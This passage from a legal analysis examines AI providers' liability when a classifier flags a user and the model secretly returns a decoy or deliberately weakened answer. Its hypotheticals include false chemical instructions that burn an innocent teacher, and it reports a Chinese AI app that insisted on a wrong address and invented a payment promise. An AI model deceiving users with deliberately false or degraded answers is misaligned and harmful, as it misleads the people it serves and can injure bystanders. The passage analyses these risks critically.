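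Syed's lawyers argued that he was addicted to violent video games and had treated the conversations as another game. An AI user could make a similar argument more easily, since people often ask chatbots for fiction or test what they will say. Prosecutors answered Syed's argument partly with evidence from outside the chat. He had applied for a loan, researched crowded places in London and handed over £150 towards a bomb. Syed pleaded guilty after the judge refused to exclude the evidence or stop the case. In the thief's case, the clinic's server records would also provide evidence from outside the chat.

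A log can't always show who was typing. TL claimed in his defence that his girlfriend had sent the messages from his phone, which she denied. People also share AI accounts, and some let other software send requests for them.

The police may also have trouble obtaining the log lawfully. American appeals courts disagree about whether officers need a warrant to open files that a company's software flagged but no employee viewed, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). In *United States v. Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit treated such a search as illegal but still admitted the evidence, which was found months later after several intervening events. Those cases concern images that software matched with known ones. If a classifier flagged the thief's conversation and no employee read it, his lawyer could argue that the need for a warrant was even clearer, because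 the police learn much less from a suspicion score than from a match.

### How the defence would use the model's part

The thief's lawyer would want the jury to see every message in which the model encouraged him. Without government involvement, these messages couldn't support an entrapment defense, but they might cast doubt on his intent. If the model proposed the target and wrote all the code while he gave one-word replies, a jury might believe that he was only curious. If he is convicted, the encouragement could still matter at sentencing. In an older English case discussed in *Looseley*, Lord Fraser accepted that inducement can reduce the degree of guilt and that the sentence can reflect this.

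The lawyer might also call the provider an accomplice. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that aiding a crime normally requires the purpose of making it succeed, not just knowledge of it. It contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads and coached the people who posted them, and several of its executives were convicted. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies but treated them like its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial.

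Like Backpage, a provider that uses a decoy prepares a special response for someone it suspects of a crime. But the provider does so to make the crime fail, so it lacks the purpose required for liability. Silent degradation is legally riskier, because a weakened answer may still contain accurate help. If the thief used that help to get in, the provider would have knowingly assisted someone it suspected. It would still have a good defence, since it was trying to hinder him.

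To argue entrapment, the thief would realistically have to show that the government was behind the model's messages. The evidence would be emails and meeting notes held by the provider and the police, which his lawyer would have to demand early. In the Google case, Rauch Sharak had to prove that the company was a government agent. The trial court had decided the point without a hearing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the sparse record didn't prove it.

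## Who is liable if a false answer causes physical harm?

In the United States, an AI provider that knowingly gives a false answer would probably be liable if an innocent user followed it and was hurt, as long as the provider should have foreseen the danger. An injured bystander would probably have a claim too, and even a real abuser might, though his own crime could defeat it. No court is known to have decided such a case, so these conclusions rest on cases about job references, a mushroom guide and a booby-trapped farmhouse. In the European Union, new liability rules cover AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it is unclear whether they apply to the text an AI system writes.

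### One decoy, three victims

Suppose a man asks a model how to make a poison. The classifier flags him, and the provider sends a decoy procedure, altered so that it can't produce the poison. Nobody has tested the altered version, and it starts a fire when he follows it. The fire burns him and spreads to the flat next door, where it injures a neighbour who has never used the model.

In the same week, a chemistry teacher asks how to safely clear out her school's old storeroom. The classifier flags her too, because her question mentions some of the same substances. The false answer she receives describes a dangerous step as safe, and she burns her hands following it.

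The provider didn't want to hurt anyone, but a decoy about a physical task has to look correct while being wrong, and whoever writes it may not know what will happen if someone follows it. Some decoys avoid this problem because they are unlikely to physically hurt anyone, such as a string of meaningless code like some of the fakes that ProAct produced.

### What knowledge changes

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, although it isn't legislation. It is a summary of the law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

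Section 310 covers anyone who makes a false statement knowing that it is false or that he lacks the knowledge he claims. He is liable for physical harm that results when somebody relies on the statement, if he intended or should have expected it to prompt an action that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The teacher's case fits this rule well. The provider intended her to believe a false answer, and it should have realised that people act on instructions about chemicals. Even if the model wrote the answer and no employee knew what it contained, the provider would still have presented as reliable something it knew it had no basis for. Its belief that she was a poisoner does not help it either, because Section 310 depends on what the provider knew about the statement.

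The provider would do better to argue that the risk was reasonable. It could say that a small chance of a fire was worth accepting to prevent a poisoning. But a refusal would also have withheld the recipe, so the provider would have to show that the deception prevented something a refusal wouldn't have.

Section 557A covers physical harm caused by fraud, including concealing a fact that someone had a duty to disclose. It requires the victim to have justifiably relied on the deception, so it could help the teacher but not the neighbour, who did not rely on it.

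The neighbour's best precedent is the Supreme Court of California's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). Four school districts had written glowing references for a former employee, Robert Gadams, allegedly knowing of complaints about his sexual misconduct. Another district hired him as a vice-principal, and a 13-year-old student said he then assaulted her. She didn't claim to have seen the references. The court held that someone who writes a reference owes third parties a duty not to misrepresent the facts if doing so would create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to them. The duty doesn't apply without physical injury or a special relationship, so a third party with only a financial loss would usually have no claim.

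The court's case was about job references, and a judge could decline to extend its rule to AI. But the reasoning fits, because a provider can foresee that a fire in a flat may hurt a neighbour who never saw the decoy.

The case is also relevant to silent degradation. The districts argued that they had merely omitted information, since their letters didn't deny any misconduct. The court called this a case of "misleading half-truths", because unreserved praise implied that Gadams was safe around students. By analogy, an answer that lists a chemical's minor hazards but deliberately omits the one that could kill may misrepresent the chemical, even if every sentence is true.

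A district that wanted to avoid liability could have disclosed everything or written a "no comment" letter without discussing Gadams's character. An AI provider can do the equivalent of the letter by refusing to answer. The Supreme Court of California had made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), in which a parole officer told a woman not to worry about a violent former partner, who later killed her. The officer had no duty to volunteer information, but once he chose to speak about her safety, he had to take reasonable care.

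That case concerned carelessness, so a provider could also be liable for an honest error in its model's safety advice. But the victim would have to prove that the provider had been careless, which is much harder if her only evidence is one wrong answer from a model known to make mistakes.

### The mushroom guide

A provider would probably cite the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) in its defence. Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, and lost.

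The court applied California law and held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, so they aren't subject to strict liability as a defective tyre would be. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. Judge Sneed worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas, and listed similar rulings about a nursing textbook and a book on metalsmithing.

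Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide. It bought finished copies from a British publisher, whereas an AI provider's own system generates the answer. The plaintiffs also did not allege that Putnam knew of any errors. The court remarked in its last footnote that a claim of intentional misrepresentation might have been stronger, but nobody had made one. *Winter* would have been a very different case if Putnam had altered the descriptions of deadly mushrooms to catch poisoners.

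The ruling gives more protection to a provider whose model simply hallucinates. The comparison with a publisher is still imperfect, because a provider designs and tests the system that produces the text.

### Can a provider set a trap for a suspected criminal?

A provider might argue that someone who asks for a poison has to accept whatever he gets. *Katko v. Briney* (1971), decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa, is a good test of that argument. People had been breaking into Edward and Bertha Briney's empty farmhouse for about ten years. The Brineys boarded it up, posted "no trespass" signs nearby and finally wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Marvin Katko came in looking for old bottles and fruit jars. When he started to open the door, the gun blew away much of his lower leg.

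Katko admitted he had come to steal and had pleaded guilty to larceny. A jury still awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The court upheld the judgment but did not decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys had objected too late. An owner can't use a mechanical device to do what he couldn't lawfully do in person, and he couldn't lawfully shoot a man for taking jars.

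By the same reasoning, if an employee couldn't lawfully talk a suspected thief into doing something likely to maim him, the company probably couldn't lawfully have its model do so either. A policy notice probably wouldn't protect the company. The court quoted a passage of the Restatement under which an owner doesn't gain the right to install such a device by announcing it.

Traps also harm people they were not meant for. The court cited a case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened a shop's unlocked front door. The chemistry teacher is in a similar position.

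A provider could try to use an exception in *Katko*. The trial judge told the jury that a spring gun could be justified against someone committing a violent felony or endangering human life. That description fits a would-be poisoner far better than a man stealing jars. But the exception covers only force that the owner could have used in person, and American law generally allows serious force in defence of others only against an immediate threat. A man typing a question doesn't yet pose an immediate threat, and the provider can decline to answer.

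The analogy fails because the injuries happen differently. The gun fired at whoever opened the door, while a decoy hurts people only if someone carries out the instructions. The Brineys also aimed a loaded gun where a person would stand, while the provider only wants an attempt to fail. The dissenting judge, Larson, noted that the couple said they had meant to scare intruders, and he would have held them liable only for negligence unless they had intended to kill or seriously injure someone.

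*Katko* therefore helps more to answer the defence that the victim was a criminal than to prove the provider's liability. Liability would rest on the false statement, and the rules on misrepresentation don't require a weapon.

The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) also makes it a crime to set a spring gun or trap for people if it can cause serious injury. A court might well refuse to call a paragraph of text a trap. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) extends *Katko* more naturally, to machines that guard property.

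### When the victim was breaking the law

Criminals can sue over their injuries, as Katko did, but some courts reject the claim if the injury resulted directly from a serious crime. In *Barker v. Kallash* (1984), a 15-year-old injured himself while building a pipe bomb and sued, among others, a younger boy who had allegedly sold the firecrackers that supplied the powder. New York's highest court rejected the claim on public policy grounds. The burned poisoner would face the same objection in New York. He could reply that nobody in *Barker* had deliberately supplied false instructions, but a judge may not be very sympathetic.

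California's Civil Code has a narrower rule, which bars negligence claims by people injured as a result of a felony they were convicted of. A claim for knowing misrepresentation isn't a negligence claim, so the poisoner might get around the bar, even if he was convicted of an attempt that could never have worked. But a jury might still blame him for most of his injuries, or doubt that the decoy caused them, for instance because he would have found an equally dangerous recipe elsewhere.

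None of this affects the neighbour or the teacher. The provider might say that the teacher broke its terms of service by asking about restricted chemicals, but that is much less serious than building a bomb.

### Product, service or speech?

The teacher may not be able to prove that the provider lied to her on purpose. A lawsuit against Google shows one unusual way to try. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him, and says the chatbot's own output stated this. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She called the theory "sensational" but wouldn't dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this theory as a way to prove actual malice, which in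 American libel law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Similar output from a chatbot could help the teacher get access to the provider's records, but it would be poor evidence at trial, since models can invent policies.

Under strict product liability, she would need to prove that a defect in the product injured her, but not that anyone lied or was at fault. However, in *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit excluded ideas and expression from this kind of liability. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

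The main AI ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which is unrelated to the parole case. A mother sued after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The judge let Character Technologies argue that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output, but wasn't prepared to hold that the output was speech, the National Law Review reports.

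*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The case later settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

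A decoy involves both content and design, the two categories the judge distinguished. The teacher burned her hands because she believed a false answer, and she received it because the provider had designed a system that replaces true answers with false ones when a score is high enough. The replacement is a design decision, so she should base her claim on it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Hardly any customer would expect deliberately false safety advice.

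California courts may be less willing to call an AI model a product. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the lawsuits consolidated there. If a court agreed, that would decide the product claims, in the National Law Review's view. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, although the court had declined to extend product liability to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product*. An injured person can therefore win even if the court doesn't consider the model a product, as long as she can prove fault.

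OpenAI also faces suits over harm to people other than the user. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling concerned overlapping state cases, not OpenAI's liability. OpenAI has asked another court to dismiss a claim over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No ruling on that request is known. A provider that sent a decoy because it suspected the user of planning harm would find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have known of the plan.

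### Section 230 and the provider's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people who sue a social network over another user's post usually lose. The protection doesn't cover content that the service itself created or developed, even in part.

A decoy answer is a clear example of a company's own content, because the provider decided that it should be false and the provider's model wrote it. The provider could argue that the model learned from other people's writing and responded to the user's prompt, but nobody else supplied the false instruction. The National Law Review considers a Section 230 defence for AI companies highly unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now focus on design rather than content. A court used the same distinction to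 reject Meta's defence in the social media addiction litigation, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

The provider would have a better argument if its model misled the teacher by quoting a real but mistaken web page, because somebody else wrote that page. The teacher could answer that she is suing over the provider's own pretence of helping her, not over the page.

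Another part of Section 230 protects services that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. This could well cover a refusal, and a provider might try to stretch it to cover silent degradation. It fits a decoy poorly because a decoy adds false material instead of restricting access, and a court may not see deception as good faith.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a social-media case that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to the blog Techdirt. Even a company with a valid Section 230 defence might therefore have to go through more of a lawsuit, including handing over documents, before the defence ends it.

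### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so it would normally govern Fable 5 as launched in June. A version substantially modified after the deadline could count as a new product.

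The new directive explicitly covers software, and its recitals mention AI systems and software that people use over the internet. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses. A manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect it introduced later through an update, which matters because a provider can switch on a decoy system long after launch.

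People can claim compensation under the directive for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property and data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. The teacher could claim for her burned hands. If the clinic's programmer installed a useless repair and intruders then erased the appointment records, the clinic could not claim compensation under these rules.

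The rules on evidence could help someone who suspects a decoy but can't prove it. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the classifier's score and the instructions it triggered, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the provider can try to rebut this. The provider can't exclude its liability in its terms of service. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was at fault, which would count against the poisoner. But the provider couldn't pay the neighbour less merely because the poisoner helped cause the fire.

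All of this depends on the decoy being part of the product. According to a recital, information is not a product and the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's highest court had taken a similar view under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object.

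A provider would say that the teacher also followed bad advice. She could fairly reply that the horseradish column was separate from the paper and ink, whereas a chatbot's function is to produce answers, so software that deliberately produces dangerous ones has arguably failed as software. The recital's examples are files with fixed content, unlike a system that composes a new answer for each user. On the other hand, if every harmful sentence made an AI system defective, the exclusion for information would have little effect for chatbots. The EU's highest court isn't known to have decided the question.

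If the provider won that argument, the teacher could still rely on national laws that require fault, which *Krone* left intact. A deliberate falsehood would make fault fairly easy to show. The provider would also struggle to blame the model. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had treated Google's AI-generated search summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims made in them.

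## What can a wrongly flagged user recover?

An accurate check can still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are abusers, and that its check catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 abusers and about 1,000 innocent users, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If the provider cuts the share of innocent users flagged to 0.01%, the check still flags about 100 of them, slightly more than the 90 abusers, and about 47% of its flags are right.

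An innocent user who got a deliberately worse answer could probably recover what she paid for it, if she found out. A larger loss, such as a month of wasted work or the cost of a data breach, would be much harder to recover. Most of the provider's usual defences are weak against a deliberate falsehood, so her main difficulty would be proof. No court is known to have decided such a claim.

### Fewer victims, but worse off

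Willison reported Anthropic's claim that hidden safeguards catch fewer innocent people, and the company's launch figures are consistent with it. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports the company's statement that over 95% of Fable sessions did not fall back to Opus, so the visible safeguards may have triggered a fallback in up to 5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the safeguards covered different subjects. Neither figure shows how many flags were mistakes. But Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, found the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

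Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 people and a hidden one wrongly flags 100. Each person who sees a notice loses ten minutes finding another tool, or about 170 hours in total. Each person who doesn't see one loses two working days to a bad answer, or 1,600 hours in total. On these invented numbers, the hidden safeguard wastes almost ten times as much time even though it flags far fewer people. It would do less damage overall only if each person it wrongly flagged lost less than ten times as much time as someone who saw a notice. That may be true of casual questions, but probably not of work that people rely on.

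A provider can also reduce visible mistakes over time. Within two months of the launch, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the 1,000 visible mistakes fell by the same proportion, 150 would remain, only 50 more than under the hidden safeguard. Anthropic credits new rules and expert advice, so it's unclear how much users' complaints contributed. Mistakes can also increase. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, its new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one.

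### A refund of 27 cents

Breach of contract is the simplest claim, because the user has to show that the provider promised something and didn't deliver it, but not that it lied or was careless. Providers rarely promise answers of a particular quality, so she would rely on the name and description of the model she paid for and any promise to announce restrictions.

American courts also read a duty of good faith into contracts. A provider whose terms let it limit the service has some discretion, but using that discretion secretly while charging the full price looks like bad faith. This argument would fail if the terms clearly allowed secret limits, because the duty doesn't override what the parties expressly agreed to.

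Even if she won, the refund could be very small. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent by the customer and $50 per million written by the model, so a 2,000-token request with a 5,000-token answer would have cost 27 cents. mkotlikov points out that the price stayed the same when the hidden safeguard was triggered, and compares this to a fuel station that charges for premium and pumps regular. Mekić's refund from X for his hidden account was also small, at $1.87.

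A user can also recover losses from the consequences of a breach of contract if the parties could have foreseen them when they made the contract. A company that sells a coding model can foresee that customers will rely on its security reviews. But business contracts often exclude or cap liability for these losses.

Consumers in the European Union have stronger rights under Directive 2019/770, which covers digital content and services. A digital service must match the contract and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect, taking into account the provider's public statements. If it doesn't, the provider must fix it, and if that fails the consumer can get a price reduction or, unless the problem is minor, end the contract. When a problem appears during a subscription, the provider has to prove that the service met these requirements. That rule would help the hobbyist whose question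 about training infrastructure got a weakened answer, although he would still need some reason to complain. National law decides whether he can also claim damages.

Under the directive, a provider can supply less than consumers would normally expect only if it specifically tells the consumer about the difference and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it when signing up. A prominent policy notice might keep silent degradation from being a misleading practice, but it wouldn't meet this standard unless the hobbyist had separately agreed to the restriction.

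Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. A provider might argue that a chatbot is a service instead, in which case the Act requires reasonable care and skill. A provider that deliberately did the work badly would be unlikely to meet that standard. Neither the directive nor the Act protects the clinic's programmer, because she uses the model for work.

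### When the only loss is money

Suppose the model left the serious flaw out of its review of the clinic's software. Thieves use the flaw to copy patients' records, and the clinic spends $80,000 on investigators and letters to patients. Nobody is hurt and nothing physical is damaged, so lawyers call this a purely economic loss.

Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, because one careless statement can cost many people money and businesses can divide that risk by contract. Many American courts therefore apply an "economic loss rule", which limits a customer to suing for breach of contract.

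Negligent misrepresentation is an exception. A business that carelessly gives false information to guide someone else's business decisions may have to pay for the resulting financial loss. In England, the House of Lords recognised this liability in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a case about a bank's careless reference for a company. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". An AI provider's warnings could protect it in the same way if it had only been careless. Silent degradation may not support this claim, because the degraded answer might contain no false statement.

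A claim for fraud, which English lawyers call deceit, avoids many of these limits. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier falsely certified that its helicopter parts met the agreed specification. The Supreme Court of California let the manufacturer sue for fraud to recover its economic losses, partly because the false certificates exposed the manufacturer to liability if a helicopter crashed. A clinic that installed a useless repair could make a similar argument about its liability to patients.

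Silent degradation is closer to *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024), in which the same court allowed some claims for deliberate concealment during a contract. The duty to disclose must exist independently of the contract, and the concealment must create a risk that the parties wouldn't reasonably have contemplated when they entered the contract. The clinic could argue that it accepted the risk of ordinary mistakes but not of deliberate ones. The provider would answer that the clinic accepted the risk that the model might miss a flaw.

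Damages for deceit can also be higher. In England, a deceiver must pay for all losses that follow directly from the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen them. An American jury may add punitive damages. But a claimant still has to put a value on her loss. An employer could claim the wages of an engineer who spent a month following deliberately misleading answers, while a hobbyist would probably get nothing for his wasted evenings.

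### Would "ChatGPT can make mistakes" be enough?

OpenAI has won a defamation case partly because of its warnings. In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it wrongly said that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company in May 2025 for three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

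One reason was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reported that Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". The answer also contained contradictions and other signs that something was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters had failed to show that Riehl believed the answer.

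A wrongly flagged user would start from a better position than Walters. He was complaining about what a sceptical journalist had read about him, whereas the clinic's programmer read the answer herself and believed it. She is also less likely to see warning signs in a decoy, because it is designed to look convincing.

The provider would still argue that its warnings made her reliance unjustified. But a warning can mislead if it presents something the company is already doing as only a possibility. The Ninth Circuit has accepted similar arguments from investors in Alphabet and Facebook, who said the companies had described security problems as hypothetical risks after they had happened. By analogy, "Claude can make mistakes" doesn't adequately describe a system that makes some mistakes deliberately. The warning would help the provider more in a case about silent degradation, because it does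 tell users that a review might miss something.

A Chinese case shows how much can depend on fault. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions, and it gave the wrong address for a campus. It then generated replies insisting that the address was correct, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and inviting him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, but the court dismissed his claim in January 2026 and neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

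Liang explains that the court treated generative AI as a service, so the user had to show that the provider was at fault, and a wrong answer alone wasn't enough. The court also held that the model's promise to pay didn't express the provider's own intention. Both points would help a provider whose model hallucinated. With a decoy, the provider chooses to give a false answer, so fault is much easier to prove and the intention to mislead is the provider's own. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it doesn't settle what a Chinese court would do if the provider had a good reason for the deception.

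### Caps and "as is" clauses

Software contracts often include an "as is" clause, which usually removes implied promises about quality but doesn't make a false statement true. A separate clause may cap what the customer can recover, for example at the fees she paid over the past year.

Some new AI clauses disclaim liability very broadly. Docker, which makes tools for programmers, disclaims liability for whatever an AI agent does, produces or omits, "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", according to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*. ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, disclaims liability for outputs from outside providers. A customer of such a company might get a weakened answer from a provider she has no contract with and be unable to claim from the company she paid.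 Splunk, a data-analysis company, appears to accept liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence or misconduct. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming.

Clauses that limit a provider's liability are much less likely to block a fraud claim. California's Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to another person or their property. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that this ban covers caps on damages for wilful injury as well as complete exemptions. But the court left companies free to limit damages for a simple breach of contract, even a deliberate one. English law also doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud in making a contract.

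How much a wrongly flagged user recovers could depend heavily on whether a court finds breach of contract or fraud. For breach of contract, a liability cap might limit the clinic's recovery for its $80,000 loss to a few hundred dollars in subscription fees, but the cap would probably not apply to fraud. A provider accused of silently degrading its service would therefore much rather admit to poor service than to deception.

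### Proving a better answer

The clinic would first have to learn that the provider had flagged its programmer. As mkotlikov observes, she would probably blame a bad answer on herself or her data. The clinic would then have to prove what the model would have written without the safeguard, and that the difference caused its loss.

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer from a rerun proves little. An expert would need to run the original request many times with the safeguard on and off. Suppose the model finds the serious flaw in 80% of runs without the safeguard and 20% with it. Of 100 users who receive weakened answers, 80 aren't told about the flaw. If the safeguard never helps the model find it, 60 of those 80 would otherwise have been told. The programmer can therefore show a 75% chance that the safeguard deprived her of the warning. That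 is enough in a civil case, where she generally has to show only that it more likely than not did so.

Suppose the flaw is harder to find, and the model reports it in 40% of runs without the safeguard and 10% with it. Ninety users out of 100 aren't told about the flaw, but only 30 of them would have been told without the safeguard. The chance that she is one of those 30 is 33%, so she would probably lose her case, even though the safeguard cut the model's success rate by three-quarters. Some courts compensate people for losing a chance, but many require proof of the loss itself.

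This test needs the original request, the same version of the model and the safeguard's settings. The programmer can save her prompts and the model's answers, along with the date and the model's name, but only the provider has that version of the model and the settings. Anthropic normally keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so she should write to the company promptly and ask it to preserve her records. In the United States, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for deleting that evidence.

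Either side can usually demand documents once an American lawsuit is under way. English courts can sometimes order disclosure before a claim begins, if the person asking is likely to sue and the documents would help settle the dispute fairly or save costs. A published policy that describes hidden limits, together with the user's request to the AI on exactly the restricted subject, would support an application much better than a vague feeling that the answers have got worse, which probably wouldn't be enough.

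A class action would spread the cost of experts and lawyers, but it works best when everyone has the same complaint. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a suit over Claude's advertised usage, which fits because it challenges the marketing of two standard plans. By contrast, people who got weakened answers would have asked different questions and suffered different losses.

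Lawyers could sue on behalf of every subscriber, arguing that a model that may secretly hold back is worth less than the one advertised. If 1,000,000 people each overpaid by 50 cents a month, their claim would be worth $500,000 a month, whereas 100 wrongly flagged users who each lost $50 would have a claim for $5,000 in total. Subscribers also wouldn't have to prove that the provider flagged them. The weakness of their claim is that most of them got everything they asked for, and many may not have cared about the restriction.

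### The man whose bank suspected him

*Shah v. HSBC* shows what can happen when an innocent customer sues over a secret suspicion. In July 2006 Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, moved about $28 million from a Swiss account to HSBC's private bank in London because someone seemed to be trying to break into the Swiss account. In September he asked HSBC to send the money back. The bank replied that it couldn't, because it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations".

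HSBC had reported Shah to the Serious Organised Crime Agency as a suspected money launderer. British law made it risky for the bank to move the money without the agency's consent, and telling Shah about the report could have been a crime. The agency consented after 11 days. HSBC also delayed three other payments, including $7,282.50 that Shah owed to a former employee called Kabra.

Kabra told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was under suspicion in Britain. Zimbabwe's central bank forced Shah to put his money into government securities, then seized them for two months and kept the interest. He and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million. By the trial, both sides accepted that the money in his accounts had not come from crime.

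In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal reversed a judge's decision to dismiss Shah's claim without a trial. The judge had reasoned that Shah could win only by alleging bad faith, which he hadn't done. Lord Justice Longmore held that HSBC had to prove it had suspected Shah, because its defence depended on that suspicion. A statement from HSBC's solicitor about unnamed employees wasn't enough. Otherwise, Longmore wrote, banks would have "carte blanche" to ignore their customers' instructions.

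The bank needed only to have thought there was a more than fanciful possibility of money laundering. It didn't have to show that its suspicion was reasonable. A classifier that is right 8% of the time might meet that standard. It would be much less likely to suffice if the provider's terms allowed restrictions only when the company "reasonably believes" that someone is an abuser.

Shah also argued that a suspicion generated by a computer wouldn't count, because no human held it. Longmore thought the position "may be less clear in theory", but could hardly imagine a report to the authorities with no human input. HSBC said at least three employees had suspected each payment. With an AI provider's classifier, the user may have her answer before any human is involved, so a court might have to decide the question Longmore could avoid.

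In a second appeal, over the disclosure of documents, the court held that HSBC had to disclose enough to establish its suspicion, and that how much was enough depended on the facts. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious minds* (2011) quotes Lord Justice Lewison's warning that a bank which makes its own case harder to prove "must live with the consequences". An AI provider whose defence rested on suspicion would likewise have to choose between disclosing details of its classifier and making its case harder to prove.

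*Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012) reached trial in the High Court more than five years after the payments. Michael Wigley, the HSBC manager who had reported Shah, gave evidence over six days. His office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and passed on about 4,500. He had thought Shah's explanation for moving the money implausible, not knowing that a colleague had checked it with the Swiss bank. He conceded that he would not have had that reason for suspicion if he had known. Mr Justice Supperstone still believed that Wigley's suspicion was honest, and HSBC won.

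The judge decided, based on the money-laundering statute, that the contract contained an unwritten term letting HSBC delay a payment it suspected until it had consent. An AI provider would struggle to find a similar term, because no known statute requires it to give suspected abusers worse answers. HSBC also delayed the payments openly, though without explaining why. The judge rejected a duty to explain mainly because an explanation might have tipped off the target of an investigation, which is a crime, and ordinary AI flags don't raise that problem.

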